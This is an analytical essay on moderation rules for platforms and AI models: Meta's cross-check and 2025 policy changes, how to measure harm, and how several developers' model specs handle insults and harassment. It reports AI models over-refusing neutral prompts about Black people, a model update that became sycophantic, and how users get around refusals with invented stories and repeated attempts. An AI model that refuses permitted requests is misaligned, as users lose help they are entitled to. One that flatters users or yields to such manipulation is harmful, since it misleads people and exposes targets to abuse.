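This simulation uses the opinions of paid crowd workers, while real moderators follow written rules that probably narrow the differences. It also measures how toxic readers find a comment, whoever it is about, rather than how much it harms its targets. But the people who label examples for a company's software are often crowd workers too. If they mostly come from one group, the company can apply their standard to everybody with perfect consistency and still protect that group best.

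### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains in *Bullying and Harassment* that it permits harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals, much as American libel law does. But public figures have had more protection than anyone else for what they post themselves.

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave posts by selected users an extra review before deleting them. The Wall Street Journal revealed the programme's scale in September 2021, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. By 2020 cross-check covered at least 5.8 million accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and journalists. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. Moderators would probably have deleted an ordinary user's post quickly, but cross-check kept them from deleting his, and tens of millions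 of people saw it.

There is a decent argument for some extra review, because wrongly deleting a president's statement or a journalist's report affects many more readers than wrongly deleting a holiday photo. But a harmful post also does more damage when it has a large audience, which is a reason to review it faster, and cross-check slowed review down. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found that cross-check reviews took more than five days on average. The post usually stayed up in the meantime. The board concluded that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests.

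Exceptions for the powerful can also be informal. ProPublica reported that Donald Trump's posts about banning Muslim immigration broke Facebook's rules, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, ordered an exemption. Leslie Mac, an activist, got her account back after the news site TechCrunch wrote about her. She said that Facebook hadn't bothered her since, while her Black female friends who wrote about race kept getting banned.

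So a company that has the same rule for everyone can still favour powerful people in how it handles appeals. Meta had a commercial reason to avoid offending people who could embarrass it, and a woman with no public profile had no comparable way to get its attention.

### Meta's rules since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It ended its American fact-checking programme, limited automatic detection mostly to severe violations such as terrorism and child abuse, and left much of the rest to user reports. Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result.

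Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules, which now let users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their race or religion. The exception is formally symmetric, since users may also call straight people mentally ill, but hardly anyone does. Meta justified the exception by citing political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people, so it evidently knew which groups would be affected.

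According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta claimed in its first report after the changes that it was making half as many moderation mistakes, and the report also showed small increases in violent content and harassment. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%.

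A company can get that result just by deleting fewer posts. Suppose it deletes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 100 of them. If it later deletes only 250 and is wrong about 25, wrongful deletions have fallen by 75% although its judgment is no better. It also leaves up 675 harmful posts that it would previously have deleted.

The share of deletions that are correct, called precision, is more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one deletion in eleven or twelve is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of everything posted, which is hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts wrongful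 removals in the third quarter of 2025 at over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

These figures don't show whose posts Meta wrongly deleted. If a tenth of its deletions affected one group and only 73% of those were correct, 93% of the rest could be correct and overall precision would still be 91%.

### Why removals don't measure harm

The number of posts a company removes depends on how hard it looks for them. Instagram's removals of hateful content rose from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million in the second quarter of 2020, according to AdExchanger, and Facebook's head of integrity mostly credited better detection. Removals can also fall when a company looks less hard, so the drop since 2025 doesn't mean that people are posting less hate speech.

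Meta's preferred measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence comes closer to measuring exposure, but it changes with the rules. Once Meta allows users to call gay people mentally ill, such posts no longer count, however many people see them. Prevalence also depends on the people who label the samples. In late 2025 the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers.

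Prevalence also gives every view the same weight. If 10,000 strangers scroll past an insult, that counts as 10,000 views, while a threat that only its target reads counts as one.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group, tried to measure the effect of the new rules more directly. Its June 2026 study used an AI system to find comments that broke Meta's current rules among nearly 8 million posted on US lawmakers' Facebook pages in the six months before the change and the six months after. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

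These figures are counts, so they may have risen partly because lawmakers received more comments of every kind once a new president took office. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised all three categories by the same factor, whereas threats and hate speech rose more than fourfold and harassment about two and a half times. But politics also got angrier for reasons unrelated to Meta, and the study didn't include another platform for comparison.

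Meta told AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct hadn't increased during 2025. This doesn't contradict the study, because comments on lawmakers' pages are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook, though the lawmakers and their staff still had to read them.

Two other checks are weaker. According to Israel National News, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 hateful or extremist accounts and posts through Instagram's ordinary reporting system in early 2026, and Instagram removed 7% of them. The group chose the items itself, so the figure is better evidence of how Instagram handles reports than of how much hate speech it carries. In 2025 the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 Meta users. Most worried that harmful content was increasing, but people who answer a campaign group's survey are probably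 more worried than most users.

European law provides far more data. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database, with the reason for each decision and whether software made it. The database has billions of entries and is the largest collection of moderation records in the world. For good privacy reasons, the entries don't record the race, religion or sexuality of the speaker or the target, so they can't show whether a uniform rule affects groups equally.

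### What carries over to a model that writes

The problem with subsets also applies to language models. If a developer forbids attacks on protected groups, users will ask for attacks on "radicalized Muslims" or "lazy Black teenagers", and the developer has to decide whether the rule covers these requests. It usually should when the adjective repeats a stereotype about the group.

Language models probably rely on group names too, since models that refused neutral English prompts about Black people accepted the same prompts in Swahili. A developer who counts refusals will have the same difficulty as Meta, because a fall in refusals could mean the model has become more accurate or merely more permissive.

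Wrongful refusals usually do less harm than wrongful deletions. When Facebook deletes Delgado's post, it removes something she has already written and may also cut her off from her readers. If a chatbot refuses to write the post, she can write it herself and publish it. So a developer can justify refusing to write insults somewhat more readily than a platform can justify deleting them. But refusing a user who wants help editing her own account of racism, or who needs a translation of a threat she has received, is much more like deleting her post.

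Platforms also have information that developers lack. Facebook can see who reads a post, and the target can report it. A developer usually doesn't know whether a user published the text, and the shop assistant can't report a conversation she never saw. A platform can also delete a post an hour later, while a developer can't take the text back. Developers therefore have to rely more on judging the request in advance.

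But developers can test that judgment far more easily than platforms can, because they can send a model the same request about a thousand different targets before releasing it. A platform has to work with whatever its users post.

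## Ways of writing the rule for a model

A developer that tests its model on a thousand targets needs a rule for deciding which differences between the responses are mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have written quite different rules, and the US government has added requirements for the models it buys.

### OpenAI's Model Spec before and after October 2026

In its October 2025 spec, OpenAI ranked its rules by who can override them. The ban on hateful content about protected groups is a "root" rule, which users can't override, but the rule against "gratuitous abuse" of individuals is a "user-level" rule, which they can override by explicitly asking. The model may therefore write abuse on request if this breaks no other rule.

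The root rule doesn't cover the savage post about how badly the shop assistant does her job, because the post mentions no protected trait. The user overrides the rule against abuse by explicitly asking for the post. Read literally, these two rules protect her no better than they protect a senator. OpenAI's usage policies forbid harassment, but they apply to users' conduct rather than the model's.

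In one of the 2025 examples, a user wants new ways to taunt a kid at school for being gay, and the model should refuse. There are at least three possible reasons: the target is a child, the user admits to bullying, and the insult is about sexual orientation. If the user wanted to taunt the child for being short, the first two reasons would remain, but we can't tell from the example whether they would be enough for the model to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 are overdetermined in this way, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

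The privacy rule in OpenAI's 2025 text does depend on the target's role, so it is not symmetric between public and private people. The model should give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one, and it should refuse to collect the home addresses of a company's employees.

The version of 29 October 2026 could help the shop assistant more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The manager's power to fire the shop assistant is one such circumstance.

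KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also added a principle of "contextual integrity". Information that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it mustn't reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The same reasoning would protect a target whose secrets the user knows.

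The practical change may be small. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the spec. The instruction to "attend to the circumstances of those affected" also leaves much to the model's judgment.

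### Anthropic's constitution and Meta's leaked rules

Anthropic relies on the model's judgement more openly. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude moved from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, but kept a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). It covers Anthropic's mainline models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

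Outside the hard constraints, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh factors such as how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether the people at risk have consented. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall.

Suppose 1,000 users ask for a savage roast of a named classmate. For 900 of them, the roast is a birthday joke between friends, while the other 100 want to humiliate the classmate. A savage roast is worth 2 units to each friendly user and does 30 units of harm to each victim. A gentle roast is worth 1.5 units and does 2 units of harm.

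| Response to all 1,000 | Value to friendly users | Harm to victims | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage roast | 1,800 | 3,000 | −1,200 |
| Gentle roast | 1,350 | 200 | 1,150 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can't tell the friends from the bullies, but with these numbers it doesn't need to, because it can write a roast that most friends will enjoy and a bully will find disappointing.

Meta's rules became public in August 2025, when Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages. Meta confirmed it was genuine. The rulebook banned hate speech but made an exception that let the company's chatbot demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. One acceptable output was a paragraph arguing that Black people are dumber than white people. The rulebook also allowed the chatbot to write a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal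 family had chlamydia, provided it added that the claim was untrue.

The exception covered protected characteristics in general, so a chatbot could have followed it symmetrically by insulting every race on request. The label on the article wouldn't have achieved much, because a user can delete the label before posting.

### The US government's demand for neutral models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

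One of the order's examples is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. Comparing these responses is a swap test, and the complaint seems fair because there was no good reason to refuse the images.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Companies have to supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. These requirements apply only to federal purchases, but a company that also sells to other customers may prefer to train one model for everyone.

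A rule against racial insults that covers every race easily complies with the order. A rule that lets users mock senators more than shop assistants should also comply, as long as the model mocks senators of both parties. A rule that gives some races extra protection is riskier. A company could publish the rule and argue that users can readily see the judgment behind it, but the order also lists racial discrimination among its objections.

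The order itself isn't ideologically neutral, since it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Another administration could keep the principle and change the examples, so a rule that depends on either side's theory of racism may not last.

### Four designs

The simplest rule is to treat everyone identically, which is called full symmetry. If the model will roast a president, it will roast a classmate in the same words.

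A second design gives everybody the same minimum protections, however powerful they are. It might rule out sexualised images of real people, invented accusations, insults about a protected trait, and help with finding somebody's home. For other requests, the model considers factors that don't name any group: whether the target has a public role and the request is about it, whether she could reply, how severe the harm would be, and whether it would be permanent. The first two factors come from *Gertz*, and the others cover harms that neither fame nor a reply can repair.

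A third design adds a list of groups that need more protection and makes the model more cautious about them. Existing models behave somewhat like this with jokes, though probably as much because of their training data as because of any deliberate decision.

The fourth design is case-by-case judgement, in which the developer describes its aims and leaves the weighing to the model. Anthropic's constitution comes closest to this. OpenAI's specs mix the first two designs, and the 2026 version adds some case-by-case judgement.

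Unequal harm alone doesn't justify the list of groups. Suppose the model refuses any joke that would do more than 2 units of harm, and a joke would do 1 unit if told about the majority and 3 if told about a minority. The common limit already blocks the joke about the minority. Lowering the limit to 1 for that minority would also block jokes that do it 1.5 units of harm, while still allowing jokes that do the majority the same amount. The lower limit makes sense only if the model underestimates harm to the minority, or if the developer thinks the same harm matters more when it falls on the minority.

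A model might not realise how often people from a group hear the same joke. But the laboratory experiments on discrimination suggest that group membership is a weak guide to how an individual will react. And if a rule lists groups whose harms get more weight because their members are badly off, the list will include some rich people and leave out many poor ones.

### Five requests

The table applies each design to five requests. The stereotype joke is one that demeans a group, such as a joke that all its members are thieves.

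| Request | Identical treatment | Floor plus factors | Stricter for named groups | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage roast of a head of state | Same answer as for the classmate | Write | Write, with more caution if the leader is from a named group | Probably write |
| Savage roast of a named classmate | Same answer as for the head of state | Write a gentle one | Depends on the classmate's group | Depends on the user's story |
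| Stereotype joke about a majority, then a minority | Write both or refuse both | Refuse both | Write the first, refuse the second | Unclear |
| Unproven accusation against a private person | Refuse | Help with the facts, refuse the accusation | Refuse | Usually refuse |
| Sexualised image of a celebrity | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Usually refuse |

Identical treatment is a problem for the first two requests because the model must either write both roasts, which helps bullies, or refuse both, which protects presidents from satire. A developer could make every roast gentle, but political satire often needs to be harsh.

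Listing groups that need more caution doesn't solve the problem of unequal harm and can make it worse. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, is a Jewish woman. A model that is more cautious about women and Jews would be more careful with her than with a 14-year-old Catholic boy whose classmates already bully him. The developer could add an exception for public figures, but then the exception, rather than the list, would prevent the mistake.

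A model that refuses both stereotype jokes can still write jokes about either group that don't demean anyone. A defender of the list could reply that the joke about the majority is harmless and that some user will want it, which is probably true of many such jokes. But the user loses one joke, and the developer doesn't have to explain why it is acceptable to call one ethnic group thieves.

All four designs mostly refuse the unproven accusation, but a user who can't prove a claim may have invented it or may be telling the truth. A cleaner whose boss assaulted her when nobody else was there usually has no proof, and a model that refuses to help her protects her boss, who has more power than she does. It would do better to help her write down what happened, with dates, for the police, a lawyer or a union. For a public post, it could help her describe what she experienced and leave out claims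 about things she didn't see. A man who has no evidence and wants a post calling a shop assistant a thief has no comparable experience to describe, unless he invents one.

The celebrity image is the easiest of the five cases. OpenAI's 2025 text mentions plans to allow some erotica for adults but rules out sexual deepfakes. Even Meta's leaked rules required the chatbot to refuse a request for a naked Taylor Swift. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, the suggested response was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Under a case-by-case design, a user could claim to be the celebrity or to have her permission, and the model would have no way to check. A fixed rule is better because acting on a false claim would cause severe damage that is hard to undo.

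### Harm prevented and requests refused

A model that distinguishes public figures from private people will sometimes misclassify them. Suppose users ask for 10,000 savage roasts a year, 8,000 of public figures and 2,000 of private people, and the model classifies 95% of each correctly. It then refuses 400 roasts of public figures and writes 100 of private people. Treating both groups identically would mean either writing all 2,000 roasts of private people or refusing all 8,000 of public figures.

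Let *H* be the net harm of a roast of a private person and *C* the cost of refusing a piece of satire. Drawing the distinction is better than writing everything if

1,900*H* > 400*C*

and better than refusing everything if

7,600*C* > 100*H*

So it is the best of the three policies whenever *H* is between about 0.21 and 76 times *C*. If the model classified only 70% correctly, the range would shrink to between about 1.7 and 9.3 times *C*. A developer therefore needs to know *H* and *C* accurately only if its model is bad at recognising public figures.

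The list of groups prevents harm to the groups on it, but it may also cause needless refusals. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises explaining the reasons for desired behaviour, partly because the company worries that a model will generalise badly from a narrow rule. A model trained to always recommend professional help when users discuss emotional topics might learn to put protecting itself before helping people. Similarly, a model trained to refuse jokes about Muslims might learn to treat Muslims as a risky subject and become less helpful to somebody planning a Ramadan dinner. The refusals of neutral prompts about Black people suggest that something like this already happens.

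### False stories and second attempts

Users who want a refused text will try to get around the rule, and each design has its own weak point.

If the model treats every target identically, users gain nothing by lying about the target, so they can only lie about the purpose or reword the request. Under the second design, a user can claim that a classmate is a local politician. The model can guard against this by treating people as private unless it has other evidence of their public role, but it will then refuse some satire about real councillors. Under the third design, a user can name a neighbourhood or a subset instead of the group, as users could on Facebook.

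Case-by-case judgement is the easiest approach to manipulate, because a model that responds to good reasons will also respond to invented ones. Asking users about their intentions doesn't help much, since a bully soon learns to give an innocent reason, such as a birthday. In its 2025 rule on illicit requests, OpenAI told the model never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

Inconsistency also helps persistent users. If the model writes a certain post only 20% of the time, five independent attempts give a user a 67% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten give an 89% chance. A 20% rate therefore protects targets from casual users but not from someone with a grudge, who is more likely to do harm.

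A user can also write the accusation himself and ask the model to correct the grammar. OpenAI's 2025 text let the model translate or tidy up some otherwise restricted material supplied by users, because they already have it and could use other tools. This is mostly right for grammar. But a fluent accusation may be more believable than a badly written one, so a model that agrees to fix the spelling shouldn't also make the claim more persuasive.

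### Predictability

OpenAI defended detailed defaults in 2025 by arguing that a model could in theory work out answers from general principles, but that doing so on the fly makes its behaviour less predictable. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it prefers judgement in most cases because people who write rules can't foresee every situation. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' approaches have moved further apart since OpenAI's update.

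The disagreement is smaller for the five requests than in general. Users constantly ask for fake sexual images and racial insults, so developers can foresee these requests, and there is little to gain from judging each one afresh. Roasts of private people vary much more. A wedding speech, a leaving card and a message to a frightened pupil can all start with the request "roast my friend Dan", and no short rule will separate them. A developer could reasonably use fixed rules for the floor and judgement above it.

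Predictability also matters to people who never use the model. Someone hurt by a post can complain effectively if a published rule forbids the post. If the developer promised only that its model would use good judgement, she has to argue that the model's judgement was bad.

### Other countries

A list of vulnerable groups written in California may be wrong for Malaysia. Chinese Malaysians are a minority there, but on average they earn more than the Malay majority. Malays hold most of the political power, and the constitution gives them a special position. A developer would have to decide which of the two groups needs extra protection from jokes, and many Malaysians would reject either answer. The developer would then have to make the same decision for every other country, and decide what to do about a user in Malaysia who is writing for readers in China.

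The second design has a different weakness abroad because it requires the model to know who the public figures are. The model has read far more about American senators than about district officials in Nepal, so it will wrongly treat more of the Nepalese officials as private and give them more protection from satire than a senator gets. A developer can reduce the problem by having the model look people up, or by having it accept the user's description of a person's office when the request concerns only official conduct. A user gains little by lying about the office, since criticism of how a mayor handled a flood makes little sense if the target isn't a mayor.

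Local law can also give powerful people special protection. In Thailand, insulting the king is punishable by three to 15 years in prison. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to follow local law where a local deployment requires it, but also to tell users what kind of information they had left out and why. That seems a sensible compromise for a company that wants to operate in Thailand, but it still gives a head of state protection that a shop assistant doesn't get. A developer should keep such exceptions out of the general rule, so that Thai law doesn't limit what a user in Brazil can read about the king.

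### People who disagree about power

Some people think white men are the most powerful group in America, and others think universities and large companies now discriminate against them. A rule is easier to defend if both sides can accept it without first agreeing on who is right.

Identical treatment does well by this standard because it requires no view about power. The second design requires only modest agreement. Most people accept that a president has a more public role than a pupil, and that losing a job is worse than an hour's embarrassment. They will still have smaller disputes about borderline cases, such as a teacher who appeared once on television, and about which traits belong in the floor.

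The list of groups does worst, even among people who don't oppose extra protection. Facebook's executives rejected such a list partly because of the groups it left out. Any list invites complaints from the groups just outside it, and a company that gives in to the loudest will end up rewarding organisation and influence, which are forms of power.

Case-by-case judgement avoids an explicit list, but critics can suspect a hidden one. If a model refuses to write a joke about one party's leader but writes one about the other's, its developer can't point to a rule that explains the difference. Publishing the aims and inviting criticism helps somewhat. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new spec. However, people who respond to such invitations are probably not typical of the people users write about.

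### What to measure

Before running swap tests, a developer should write down which swaps ought to change the response. Under the second design, replacing a classmate with a president should change it, but replacing a Black classmate with a white one should not.

The developer needs about 1,100 responses for each target to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests 100 pairs of groups at that level, it should expect about five false alarms when no differences exist, so it has to correct for this or repeat the tests that show a difference.

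Developers should report refusal rates along with how often the model refuses legitimate requests and how often it fulfils harmful ones. They need both figures for public and private targets, for each protected group, and for each major language. They should also weight the results by how often users make each request.

To test for gaming, the developer can pay people to obtain texts that the rule forbids, and record how many attempts and which lies they needed. It should repeat all these tests after every update, because a model that followed a rule before an update may not follow it afterwards. *SpecEval* notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's spec prohibited this.

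The developer could also measure how acceptable a rule is. It could show half the raters a rule that protects one group more, and show the other half the same rule with the groups reversed. If people approve of the rule only when it favours their own side, their support comes from loyalty and will disappear when the list of favoured groups changes. The raters should come from several countries, and the developer should look at approval in the least satisfied group as well as the average.

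Harm to targets is the hardest thing to measure. The developer can give people who never used the model a way to report texts about themselves, but most won't know that a model wrote the texts. Rare harms are hard to measure even with good data. If a developer followed up 3,000 savage posts about private people and found that nobody had lost a job, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 lost jobs a year if the model wrote a million such posts annually.
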